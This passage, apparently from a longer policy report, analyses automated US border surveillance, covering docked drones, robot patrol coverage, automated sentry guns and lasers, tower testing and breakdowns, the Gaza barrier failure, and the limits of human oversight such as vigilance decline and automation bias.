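In November 2026, CBP asked companies about docked drones that would take off within five minutes of an alert, with a goal of three. According to Rahman, the drone's software could find and track people, vehicles and suspected contraband by day or night, and point the camera at them before alerting agents. A drone might therefore be filming someone before any agent knew about it. Afterwards, the drone would fly back, land and recharge without a pilot. CBP may invite some companies to demonstrate their drones before it decides whether to buy any.

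By February 2026, more than 1,000 US police, fire and other emergency agencies had the federal waivers they need to automate launches of similar drones, according to Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*. Having a waiver doesn't mean that an agency has started a drone programme.

A crew on standby can also launch a drone quickly. In Brownsville, Texas, a homeowner reported two people moving through thick brush in the dark, and Border Patrol agents on foot could not find them. A soldier and an airman launched a drone within minutes of the agents' request, according to the U.S. Army's *Texas National Guard drone teams support border partners, strengthen Guard readiness* (2026). A dock's main advantage is that the agency does not need to keep such a crew near every stretch of border.

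Minutes matter because people keep walking. If a sensor loses someone who walks at speed v, then after time t they may be anywhere in a circle with the area

area = π × (v × t)²

The circle keeps growing after takeoff while the drone is on its way. The table assumes that the person walks at 1.2 metres a second, a reasonable pace over rough ground, and that the drone flies at 15 metres a second.

| Area in which the person may be | Launch after 3 minutes | Launch after 5 minutes |
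|---|---|---|
| At takeoff | 0.15 km² | 0.41 km² |
| On arrival from a dock 1 km away | 0.28 km² | 0.61 km² |
| On arrival from a dock 5 km away | 1.19 km² | 1.81 km² |

Meeting the three-minute goal cuts the area to search by almost two thirds at takeoff, but by only a third by the time a drone arrives from a dock 5 kilometres away. A slow launch from a nearby dock leaves a smaller area to search than a fast launch from a distant one. CBP could therefore meet its goal and still have trouble finding people if it spaced the docks too widely.

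The circle is also harder to search than its size suggests, because it keeps growing. A drone that films a strip 100 metres wide at 10 metres a second covers 1,000 square metres each second. The circle grows by 2πv²t each second, which passes 1,000 square metres within two minutes of the last detection. In every case in the table, the drone arrives too late to film the whole circle.

Knowing the person's direction greatly reduces the area the drone has to search. If the tower's track gives the person's heading to within 30 degrees either side, and the person keeps to it, the drone has to search only a sixth of the circle. That area takes 11 minutes to outgrow the camera's coverage. The TALOS command centre offered a simple version of this. When the sensors lost someone, its map showed the track so far and a circle of possible positions based on the person's last speed.

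### How robots share a long border

Without an alert to fly or drive to, a robot finds people only if it happens to pass them. Suppose a ground robot drives back and forth along 30 kilometres of border at 3 metres a second. If L is the length, v the speed and n the number of robots with equal shares, the time between visits to the end of a share is

T = 2L / (n × v)

One robot patrolling a 30-kilometre stretch returns to each end every 5.6 hours. Three robots covering 10 kilometres each cut this to 1.9 hours, which is still long enough for someone to walk 8 kilometres. Returning to each end within ten minutes would take 34 robots, more than one per kilometre. At that density, fixed sensors would probably be a better purchase.

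Someone who sees a robot turn round at the end of its stretch knows it will be gone for almost two hours. Turning back at random points would prevent this, as random schedules do for human patrols, but would make some gaps between visits longer.

Cueing solves most of this problem. Towers or buried sensors watch continuously, and the robots wait for an alert. If each of the three robots waits in the middle of its 10-kilometre stretch, no alert is more than 5 kilometres from the nearest robot. A ground robot takes up to 28 minutes to reach an alert, and a drone flying at 15 metres a second takes less than six.

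A common way to divide alerts among the robots is an auction, in which each robot's software calculates how long it would take to reach the alert and the robot with the shortest time responds. If robots are waiting at kilometres 5, 15 and 25 and an alert comes from kilometre 12, they would take 39, 17 and 72 minutes to reach it, so the middle robot goes. The other two can each move 2.5 kilometres towards the centre, which leaves no point more than 7.5 kilometres from a waiting robot.

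An auction can assign robots to alerts without an operator, but someone has to choose the bidding rule. If bids depended only on travel time, a robot would go to a nearby cow before a collapsed person farther away. The agency can prevent this by making bids also account for the probability that each alert is real and how serious it would be to miss it.

Auctions also require the robots to exchange messages. If the radio link between two of them fails, both may go to the same alert, or each may wait for the other. Engineers can program robots on neighbouring stretches to meet where the stretches join and swap data at short range. A robot that misses a meeting has probably failed, so its neighbours can extend their patrols to cover the gap.

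### Lost links, collisions and the return flight

An operator needs a working data link to supervise a robot. TALOS had a main radio network that could carry four video channels and a backup that used a commercial mobile phone network. During the trials, other customers' traffic left too little capacity on the backup for video, so the team tested it only with commands and status reports. If the main network had failed in use, the operator could still have told a vehicle to stop but could not have seen what was in front of it. The vehicle would then have had to rely more on its own obstacle avoidance.

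The safest response to a lost link depends on the machine. A ground vehicle can usually stop and wait, although it becomes an obstacle if it stops on a road. A boat that stops its engine drifts. A drone that hovers in place drains its battery, so its software commonly waits briefly for the signal to return, then climbs above any known obstacles and flies home.

Wind affects when the drone has to turn back. A drone that is 5 kilometres from its dock and flies at 15 metres a second needs 5.6 minutes each way in still air. If it has a 30-minute battery and the agency keeps six minutes in reserve, it has about 13 minutes over the person. With a 5-metre-a-second headwind, the flight home takes 8.3 minutes, so a drone whose software ignored the wind would use nearly half the reserve.

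A thirteen-minute flight is often too short to keep a person in view until a patrol arrives. If the patrol needs 40 minutes, four drone flights are needed in turn, and each change of drone may lose the person or switch to following someone else. A drone that has to leave an injured person because its battery is low should at least keep the alert open and pass on the person's last position.

Collisions are harder to avoid at higher speeds. A ground robot moving at 3 metres a second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops in less than 4 metres. A drone flying at 15 metres a second with the same reaction time needs 30 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it must detect a power line from at least that far away. Drones can avoid one another by flying at different assigned heights, but this does not protect a helicopter whose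 pilot does not know about those heights.

### From following a person to firing

The software that keeps a camera pointed at a person can also keep a gun aimed at them. The South Korean company Samsung Techwin and Korea University built the SGR-A1 for the country's border with North Korea. This fixed sentry gun combined a machine gun with cameras, tracking software and voice recognition. It detected and followed people automatically, but accounts conflict on whether it could also fire automatically.

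Jean Kumagai reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a Samsung engineer believed a person should make the final decision to shoot. The same article described an automatic mode in which Samsung's gun could fire without a person's decision. In 2010, when South Korea was testing the guns on the border, a company spokesman told Stars and Stripes that they could not fire automatically at what they detected. Both accounts may be accurate if the company removed or disabled the automatic mode before installing the guns, but the army has kept the details secret.

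Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, has described a similar choice more clearly. Its engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version of their Super aEgis II turret could fire by itself, but that customers asked for safeguards. An operator now had to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a command to shoot. The turret therefore needed permission, rather than new sensors, to go from following a target to firing at it. Kumagai also reported that the SGR-A1 did not have to tell friend from enemy, because soldiers presume that anyone crossing the demilitarised zone is hostile. That presumption would be indefensible on most borders, where correctly labelling a target as a person gives no grounds for force.

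On the US border with Mexico, drone defences have come closest to combining automation with force. In February 2026 the US Army lent CBP a laser weapon called LOCUST, made by AeroVironment, and CBP fired it near El Paso at what it took to be a drug cartel's drone. According to WRVO (2026), an official told NPR that CBP had shot down the object, which appeared to be a party balloon, but the Associated Press reported that the laser hit nothing.

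The second case is better established. About two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, that turned out to belong to CBP (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *Our heads are exploding*, Associated Press). Congressional aides told Reuters that it was an accident, according to The Jerusalem Post. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) identifies the weapon as another LOCUST. The military, CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls US airspace, said in a joint statement that the drone was "seemingly threatening". They did not say whether software or a person made that judgement, so the case is evidence of a failure to identify a friendly drone but does not show that a machine chose its own target.

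The FAA closed airspace after both firings. It then agreed with the Pentagon to test the lasers in New Mexico (Ding, 2026). By September a laser was in use at the border again and had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks. Military officials said drone activity fell by 75% over the same period (CBS News, 2026). The laser may have caused some of that drop, but the military was also using other defences, which brought down nearly all of the more than 100 drones it stopped in August.

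The risk of shooting down a friendly drone will grow as more of them fly. Rahman reports that CBP detected 34,682 drone flights within 500 metres of the Mexican border in fiscal year 2025. CBP's own teams flew small drones about 24,000 times in roughly the first nine months of that year. Many of the CBP flights were probably further from the border, so these figures don't show what share of the detected flights was friendly. Docked drones that take off on an alert would add flights that no crew had announced by radio. Before takeoff, their software would have to send the planned route to everyone nearby who is authorised to shoot drones down.

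## Testing, breakdown and deliberate interference

When software monitors a border, fewer people can notice that it has stopped working. An agency therefore needs to check separately whether its equipment works, whether the alerts are right, whether the alerts help agents, and whether the system would withstand an attempt to disable it.

### Availability, accuracy, effectiveness and resilience

Availability is the share of time a system is switched on and working. Accuracy is how reliably a working system detects what is there without raising false alarms. Effectiveness is how much more agents achieve with the system than without it. Resilience is the system's ability to keep working, or recover quickly, when someone attacks it.

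The table compares two hypothetical towers. Tower A stands near a road, on a stretch where agents already caught many people by following footprints. Tower B stands in a remote area.

| Measure | Tower A | Tower B |
|---|---|---|
| Time the tower is working | 98% | 80% |
| People detected while it is working | 50% | 90% |
| All passing people who trigger an alert | 49% | 72% |
| Alerts a patrol reaches in time | 60% | 20% |
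| People caught with the tower | 29% | 14% |
| People agents would have caught anyway | 25% | 2% |
| Gain from the tower | 4 points | 12 points |

Tower A has better availability and more arrests, but Tower B is more accurate and adds three times as much to what agents achieve. The table doesn't measure resilience. If both towers send their data through one radio relay, a person who damages the relay cuts off data from both.

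The calculation also assumes that breakdowns are unrelated to crossings. Suppose a solar-powered tower is down for 6% of the year, always at night, and nights make up half the hours but bring 80% of the crossings. The tower is down for 12% of night hours and misses almost 10% of all crossings, even if its detector makes no mistakes while running.

### What the tower programme's goals measure

GAO reported in its 2026 assessment that CBP's older towers have met all three of the programme's performance goals. The goals date from November 2021 and cover detection, availability and data transmission. GAO does not give the required detection rate, or the distance and weather conditions at which a tower must achieve it. As GAO describes them, the goals do not cover false alarms, arrests, rescues or performance under attack.

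Only the availability goal has a published figure. GAO's previous assessment puts it at 94%, which allows each tower about 22 days out of action a year. Across 830 towers, that would mean about 50 out of action on an average day.

A goal recorded as met may not reflect current performance. The previous assessment also listed all three goals as met, yet officials told GAO that two types of tower had averaged less than 94% availability between October 2023 and March 2024. The 2026 assessment is also inconsistent. Its summary of DHS's large programmes omits the towers from the list of those that have met at least one goal, which puts them among the 15 that have not started testing. The most likely explanation is that the older towers passed their tests under the four separate programmes that DHS merged in 2022.

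Testing of the towers CBP plans to install next has not begun. The merged programme has never had an approved baseline, the cost, schedule and performance goals against which auditors measure delays and overruns. Officials blamed changes in funding and instructions to buy autonomous towers, as well as the unsettled future of the shared map. Because there was no baseline, the planned total could grow from 350 towers to about 2,300 without counting as a breach. In August 2024, DHS barred the programme from buying more than 175 additional towers until it had a baseline. CBP ordered more than 200 extended-range towers in December 2025, and GAO's 2026 account of the programme does not explain how the restriction applied to that order. By then DHS had also decided to dissolve the office that oversaw its large purchases.

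The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2015), described two weaknesses in military requirements that also apply to border surveillance. Some requirements set technical figures that are not tied to the mission, and others cover only narrow conditions although forces will certainly use the equipment in different ones. CBP's integrated fixed towers had the second weakness. According to later notes on GAO's *Arizona Border Surveillance Technology Plan* (2014), CBP tested the towers with users at only one site, in October and November 2015, although it planned to install them at dozens of sites in southern Arizona. The autumn test also left out the summer heat that weakens thermal cameras. DHS had approved production before the testing began, and it rejected GAO's call for fuller trials, saying that its tailored tests would provide much, if not all, of the same insight.

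CBP has tested its tunnel sensors more thoroughly. Each section gets a year of operational use and a week of physical testing, and the agency used results from the year-long trials to help choose among three vendors.

### CBP's autonomy test

By April 2026, four vendors had passed the autonomy test that the July 2025 budget law requires, and Commissioner Rodney Scott told a House hearing that month that a second round would follow in a month or two, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*. Scott said that agents and third-party validators take part in the testing.

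Citizen Portal's *CBP defends border wall progress and autonomous tower testing, cites drug‑interdiction gains* (2026), an AI-written summary of the hearing, adds that field testing is phased and that agents will try the towers before full procurement. It quotes Scott as saying that agents can take over a tower if they want to. Committee members pressed CBP to keep validating the towers in the field before signing large contracts.

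CBP issues the certification, but these accounts don't identify the validators, say how much of the test they run, or give a pass mark, detection rate or false alarm rate. GDIT's announcement of its own pass, carried by Intelligence Community News, says certification shows the towers meet the law's funding requirements. A buyer can therefore tell that the towers are eligible, but not which of the four vendors' towers misses the fewest people.

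A pass mark would mean little without the number of trials. A tower that misses one person in ten still has a 12% chance of detecting all 20 people in a test with 20 staged crossings. To be 95% confident that a tower detects at least 95% of people, testers need 59 crossings without a miss, because

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

Each set of conditions needs its own 59 crossings. Testing day and night, summer and winter, walking and lying down, and single people and groups gives 16 combinations, or 944 crossings. A tower could work well at night and badly on summer afternoons, and an average over all the crossings would not show this, so testers would have to report each combination separately.

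Staged crossings also provide almost no information about false alarms. To measure those, testers have to run a tower for weeks at its intended site, among the local cattle, wind and traffic. CBP's phased field tests could provide this information if agents record what they find at each alert.

Footprints offer a rough check on how many people a tower in service fails to detect. Border Patrol agents drag tyres behind vehicles to smooth dirt roads and then look for fresh tracks, EFF's Dave Maass told Harff in *New AI surveillance towers from General Dynamics deployed along US-Mexico border*. If tracks show that 40 people crossed a road within a tower's range and the tower reported 30 of them, it missed a quarter. The true share could be higher, since people who try to hide from a camera may also hide their tracks.

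### The broken-camera memo

In October 2024, NBC News reported on an internal Border Patrol memo about failures in the agency's main camera system on the Mexican border. About 150 of 500 tower cameras were not working, and the memo described "significant impacts" on operations, according to Fox News. Officials pointed out that the border has other layers of security.

Accounts of the scale differ. EFF describes about 150 affected towers rather than cameras, which matters because each tower usually carries two sets of cameras. If 30% of the sets fail independently, both sets fail on only 9% of towers, but if the cause is a fault in the power supply or data link, 30% of towers may lose both sets.

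Leaders of the House homeland security committee gave a higher figure for the upgraded part of the system. Green, Higgins and Bishop (2024) wrote that, according to multiple sources, more than 66% of its cameras were broken. The sources also said that some of the busiest sectors had nearly 50 or more cameras offline and that several towers had been out of service for over a year. This figure and the memo's could both be right if the upgraded cameras were among the memo's 500 and there were fewer than about 227 of them.

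CBP keeps daily availability reports that could settle the question. The committee asked for the reports from three dates, but the department had not supplied them by 31 October, when Green (2024) issued a subpoena. The committee's figure therefore relies on unnamed sources.

A government official blamed outdated equipment and outstanding repairs. The Federal Aviation Administration was responsible for those repairs under an agreement with CBP, and it used contractors. GDIT, which had supplied many of the towers, told Harff that it had no contract to monitor or maintain them.

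The breakdowns were predictable. In February 2024, GAO had reported that CBP expected funding to operate and support its towers to fall short by 23% that fiscal year and 36% the next. GAO warned, in a passage quoted by the magazine Reason, that towers could stop working. CBP was also short of technicians. The DHS inspector general's *CBP Has Improved Southwest Border Technology, but Significant Challenges Remain* (2021) found that one sector had two technicians for more than 165,000 square miles.

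CBP officials told GAO that the availability of the older camera masts and fixed towers has improved since February 2025, which they credited to a better supply of spare parts and new radars, cameras and power equipment. GAO gives no figure for the improvement. GDIT's sales page *Relocatable Autonomous Surveillance Towers* advertises availability above 98%, but this is a supplier's number and does not measure how many people the towers detect. CBP also says it will need more money for maintenance than it has planned, so the shortage behind the earlier failures could return.

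### Measuring the contribution to arrests

The Border Patrol tracks how useful its technology is partly by counting "asset assists", which agents record when an asset such as a tower, camera or dog team contributes to an arrest or seizure. GAO found that for 69% of apprehension events in the Tucson sector between fiscal year 2010 and June 2013, agents had not recorded whether any asset helped.

The Border Patrol began requiring agents to record which equipment had assisted in an arrest in June 2014, but some of the records were wrong. GAO's *Southwest Border Security* (2017) reports that stations in the Rio Grande Valley credited integrated fixed towers with about 500 assists in the second half of 2016, although the sector had no such towers. Agents had probably credited the wrong equipment rather than invented the arrests, but a manager using the data to decide what to buy would still have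 been misled.

New guidance followed in 2018. In February 2020, Border Patrol officials told GAO that the data in their performance reports were reliable. But between October 2019 and February 2020, supervisors told the DHS inspector general's auditors that entries varied with each agent's interpretation and were often inaccurate. One supervisor said that checking a single sector's records took two full-time staff. The inspector general concluded that CBP had neither a standard process nor reliable data for assessing its technology, although CBP planned to spend $28 million on 30 more autonomous towers.

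GAO closed its recommendation in 2022 after officials demonstrated a model that helps them decide which resources a station needs. The demonstration is good evidence that the agency uses its data, but weaker evidence that the supervisors' complaints no longer apply. In 2026, GAO reported that the Border Patrol still had to develop and implement performance measures for the Canadian border.

Even a perfect count of assists would not measure effectiveness. If towers assist with 100 arrests and agents would have made 70 anyway, the towers added 30. The count also omits wasted effort. Agents from one California station routinely drove 45 minutes or more to check sensor alerts in places without cameras, and sometimes found that wind or an animal had triggered the sensor.

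Estimating what would have happened without the towers requires a comparison. Treyger, Robbins and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures*, used statistical methods designed for cases where equipment was not assigned at random. One such method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that received towers with the change in similar places that did not. If arrests fell from 100 to 70 in the first group and from 100 to 90 in the second, the estimated effect of the towers is 20 fewer arrests.

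Arrests fell where CBP installed integrated fixed towers, the clearest result in this DHS-funded research. Treyger and colleagues see strong evidence that the towers deterred some people from crossing there, but stress that the result's meaning is ambiguous and that there were few installations. The evidence that tethered balloons raised arrests, perhaps by helping agents see more, was weaker. *Quasi-Experimental Evaluations of Border-Enforcement Measures*, a journal article by Robbins, Treyger and Chang (2025), reports the same main finding.

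Some people may have given up, and others may have walked around the area the towers cover, as one official quoted by EFF said they did. These detours can also distort the comparison. If 20 people move from a tower zone into a comparison zone and agents catch all of them there, arrests fall by 20 in one place and rise by 20 in the other. The estimated effect is then 40 arrests, although nobody has stopped crossing. Treyger and colleagues recommend also studying the unwatched routes around each tower.

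### Sabotage and weak computer security

Smugglers sometimes attack border sensors. CBP officials told GAO that deliberate sabotage had helped delay the installation of tunnel sensors. The damage cost about $75,000, and CBP added security around the site.

Computer security is harder to assess from outside. In 2019 and 2020, the inspector general's specialists tested 137 devices in three Border Patrol systems, including the camera towers and the software that handles ground-sensor alerts. They found 237 instances of missing software fixes for serious weaknesses. The camera system met 99% of the recommended security settings, while the system agents use to process arrests met 38%. A contractor explained that CBP held back fixes and settings that interfered with normal operation. In one case, a security control would have stopped the video software from working. CBP agreed to correct the problems.

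### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

The worst known failure of a border surveillance system happened in Israel. In December 2021, Israel completed a barrier around Gaza that had taken three and a half years to build and cost about $1.1 billion. It combined a fence six metres high with an underground wall, tunnel sensors, radar, cameras and remotely operated machine guns. Soldiers in control rooms watched the screens and fired the guns, so a person still had to decide to shoot.

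On 7 October 2023, attackers led by Hamas disabled many of the cameras, guns and communication links at the start of their assault and broke through the fence in dozens of places. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. They overran the base at Nahal Oz, where surveillance soldiers monitored part of the border, and killed 53 soldiers there. Sensors that still worked were of little use without people to watch their feeds or troops close enough to respond.

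Separate pieces of equipment offer little protection if they depend on the same link. Suppose three neighbouring towers each work 94% of the time and fail independently. All three would then be down together for about two hours a year. If they also share a data link that is down 1% of the time, the operator loses all three for almost 90 hours a year. Independent failure is an even worse assumption when an attacker can choose what to damage.

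The barrier's sensors and operators had detected some of the preparations. For months, surveillance soldiers had reported unusual training near the fence, and survivors said their superiors had dismissed the reports. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in The New York Times in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier. The plan included disabling the cameras and automated guns, but officials judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. On the night before the attack, intelligence officers noticed further signs and senior commanders discussed them, but the army did not reinforce the border in time.

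The Israeli military concluded in its own inquiry, published in February 2025, that it had failed to protect civilians. Commanders had believed that Hamas was deterred and that intelligence would warn them of any large attack, so they had kept few troops near the fence. Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, found in its own investigation in March 2025 that it could have prevented the massacre if it had acted differently. In November 2025, a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman judged several of the military's inquiries inadequate.

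Most peacetime borders will never face thousands of armed attackers, and smugglers and migrants usually want to avoid attention. The Gaza attack therefore can't be used to estimate how often a civilian system will fail or how accurate CBP's software is. The shared links and discounted warnings are more relevant, because a civilian agency can have both.

An agency can reduce the danger by treating the loss of a tower's signal as an alert and sending someone to look. This works only if such losses are rare. When 50 towers are out of action on an ordinary day, an operator has little reason to suspect deliberate interference if another one loses its signal.

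## Human oversight and its limits

When people raise concerns about a detector's mistakes, officials often say that a person makes the final decision. European Union law also requires human oversight of some border systems. The protection this gives depends on when the person becomes involved and what they can see at that point.

### Approval, intervention and review

Human oversight can take three forms. With approval, often called having a human in the loop, the machine doesn't act until a person agrees. With intervention, the machine acts by itself, but a person can stop or correct it. With review, a person examines the record afterwards, which may improve later decisions but can't undo what the machine did.

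| Event | What happens without a person | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tower raises an alert | Software detects, classifies and reports the object | Intervene by dismissing the alert or taking over the camera |
| Tower raises no alert | Software discards everything below its threshold | Review the footage later, if the agency kept it |
| Drone launches itself | The drone takes off, flies to the alert and films | Intervene by recalling it, or review the video |
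| Patrol sets out | Nothing | Approve or refuse |

Only the patrol needs approval. An operator can recall a drone only after noticing that it has left.

### Missed people never reach the operator

The argument that a system is safe because a person makes the decisions holds only if the operator sees the cases that matter, has time to judge them, has information that does not come from the software, and is free to disagree with it.

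Missed detections are enough to refute the claim that the operator sees the cases that matter. Take the illustrative tower whose alerts are right 19% of the time. Each day it detects 9.5 of the 10 people who pass and raises about 40 false alerts. Suppose the operator accepts 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones. Patrols then make 4 wasted trips a day instead of 40, and 68% of the alerts they respond to are real. But the operator also dismisses almost one real alert a day, so the number of people missed rises from 0.5 to about 1.5. If d is the tower's detection probability and a is the share of real alerts that the operator accepts, then

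share of people found = d × a

This can never exceed d. Approval is a good safeguard against false alarms, but it can only increase the number of people missed.

Someone watching live pictures can notice a person even if the system sends no alert. But GAO says autonomous towers "do not need to be continuously monitored". Border Patrol officials said they like their oldest camera system least, partly because someone has to watch it. Autonomous towers save labour, but an agency that stops watching their pictures loses the chance to notice, in real time, a person the system has missed.

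### One alert every 88 seconds

The illustrative tower raises 49 alerts a day. An operator monitoring 20 such towers gets about 41 an hour, or one every 88 seconds. If alerts arrive at random and each takes a minute to check, an alert waits about a minute on average before the operator gets to it. If each takes 80 seconds, the average wait is nearly seven minutes, because the operator has little spare time to catch up after a busy spell. At 90 seconds each, the queue keeps growing.

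Real alerts take longer to handle than false ones because the operator has to brief a patrol and follow the track. If a false alert takes one minute and a real one takes five, each hour's alerts require 73 minutes of work. The workload could be heavier at night. If two thirds of the alerts came during 12 hours of darkness, they would arrive every 66 seconds. The power to intervene is also less useful when the operator is busy. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers a kilometre in 67 seconds, so it could reach someone before the operator had finished with an earlier alert.

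If the tower's detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of other objects instead of 2%, the operator's load would fall from 73 minutes of work per hour to 43.

### Too few people at the screens

The Border Patrol employs specialists to monitor its cameras and ground sensors on the Canadian border. GAO found that the Border Patrol had filled only 88 of the 115 specialist posts, or 77%, at the end of fiscal year 2024. The gap was worst in the Swanton sector, which includes Vermont. Agents there made 19,773 of the northern border's 24,968 apprehensions that year, but the sector had filled only 57% of its specialist posts. The Spokane sector had 167 apprehensions and had filled 92% of its posts.

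The specialists also answer agents' radio calls and write intelligence reports. If all 88 worked 40 hours a week and never took leave, about 21 would be on duty at any moment. Each would have to monitor nearly 240 of the 4,992 ground sensors, plus a share of the cameras. Staff at some stations can view certain cameras, which eases the load a little. Officials from three sectors told GAO that staff shortages at their communications centres reduced their ability to monitor the equipment.

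The Border Patrol created the specialist job in 2018 with higher pay than the job it replaced, but the share of posts filled did not rise. The official in charge of workforce planning told GAO that the agency had no plans to improve recruitment or retention and expected the specialists to leave for better careers. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) recommended a plan to close the staffing gap, and DHS agreed. MacLeod (2026), in *Northern Border Security*, told Congress in June that CBP was taking steps to hire more specialists and would study whether it could pay them to stay. DHS expected to finish this work by January 2027.

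The northern border had only three autonomous towers at the end of fiscal year 2024, so most of the surveillance equipment there still depended on people to watch or check it. The staff shortage supports CBP's case for automation, but it also weakens the claim that a person will always be available to judge what the equipment reports.

### How well people keep watch

An operator with plenty of time can still overlook things. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They began to miss more jumps after about half an hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. According to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, it typically begins within 15 minutes in laboratory tasks. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15%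 fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two possible reasons why observers detect fewer targets the longer they watch. They may become worse at telling targets from everything else, or more reluctant to report what they see. An agency could counter reluctance by telling operators to report doubtful cases, but this would do little for operators who could no longer tell a person from a bush.

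Studies of professionals doing their real work are rarer and have more encouraging results. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 professional readers who examined breast scans from 1,069,566 women. The readers found the same share of cancers throughout runs of up to 200 women without a long break. They also became faster and called fewer women back for further tests. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th woman. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of the vigilance decrement in real work, two of which involved radar operators. One of the radar studies found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes but gave few details of its methods, and the other, with 16 operators, found none.

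The breast-scan readers had to make a decision on every scan, but they set their own pace and chose their own breaks. An operator who works through alerts also has to make a decision on each one, but the pace depends on when the alerts arrive. An operator who watches an empty valley for hours has a task closer to that of Mackworth's observers. Automatic alerts may therefore reduce the boredom that CBP blames for missed detections.

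None of these studies tested border guards. The participants most like them were 84 active-duty infantry personnel who regularly monitored security cameras. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) compared them with 87 university students and staff who had never done this work. Everyone watched a film of an alley and described any suspicious behaviour aloud. During a staged drug deal and bicycle theft, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds and either put down a suspicious parcel or stood there dressed as a pirate.

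In a CCTV monitoring study by Näsholm and colleagues, 66% of participants failed to report correctly an unexpected woman who appeared in the background, either dressed as a pirate or with a parcel. The pirate was missed by 79% and the woman with the parcel by 55%. Soldiers did no better than novices, and participants who watched for 43 minutes did not do significantly worse than those who watched for two. The woman was easy to see, since all 20 people in a pilot test spotted her when told to look for her. Even when any mention of a figure in the background counted as a success, 39% of participants missed her. An operator who is following one group of walkers could easily overlook another on the same screen.

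People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated luggage search that Näsholm and colleagues cite, people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did. On a quiet day, only 2% of the illustrative tower's alerts are correct. If the luggage results applied to the tower, its operator would dismiss about a quarter of the correct alerts.

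The evidence on repeated false alarms is mixed. Both main studies observed professionals at work. In one, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Between 87% and 99% of the alarms, depending on the ward, needed no action. The more such alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the more slowly nurses responded to the next alarm. The nurses' workload may explain part of the delay.

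Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 warnings to US air traffic controllers that aircraft were on conflicting courses, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings did not ignore more of the real ones or respond to them later. Controllers often redirected aircraft before a warning came because they were already following the traffic on radar. A border operator who looks at a surveillance tower's images only after an alert has not been following events in this way.

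Software can also redirect an operator's attention. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) had 25 students, most with military training, command three simulated drones protecting a convoy. An eye tracker followed their gaze, and if they had not noticed an important change within three seconds, the display showed a message, changed colour or flashed. Scores were significantly higher with these cues overall (p = 0.013), but only participants who had first done a session without cues clearly benefited. Those who had the cues in their first session scored about the same in both (p = 0.77), so practice may explain part of the gain. The cues did not significantly shorten the time participants took to decide after an interruption. At a border, such cues could help an operator who had overlooked an alert, but they could not help if the surveillance tower had never detected the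 person.

### When people follow the software

An operator's approval adds information only if the operator has information that the software lacks. If the software has labelled a three-pixel blur as a person, an operator looking at the same blur can tell little more. An operator who repeated the software's label would accept every alert, and only 19% of the illustrative tower's dispatches would be justified, instead of 68%. A view from another tower or a call to a rancher would give the operator a better basis for disagreeing.

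Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, even when other available evidence contradicts it. The largest experiment on it in a security setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries to decide whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from either an algorithm or a human analyst and which was randomly right or wrong. They could then change their answer.

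In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants, none of whom took part in a professional capacity, changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice rather than error. Participants had also been right in only 53% of the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

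*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the comparison group in 9.0%, including rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to it, and they took the test three years after the comparison group. They were also future officers rather than experienced ones.

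Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, but this figure is hard to interpret. Judging by the number of cases, it seems to cover every easier round with advice from the algorithm, including those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. If it does, participants who were right from the start and had no reason to switch were counted as having rejected the advice.

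Neither experiment tested whether people overlook something because the software has raised no alert, which is the greater danger at a border. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with 80 students doing a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that warned them of events, and the rest had only the instruments. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for those without it. The instruments showed these events to both groups, so the students with the aid had probably stopped checking the instruments. This is evidence that a live picture gives limited protection when an operator has learned to wait for alerts.

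### Whether an operator can say no

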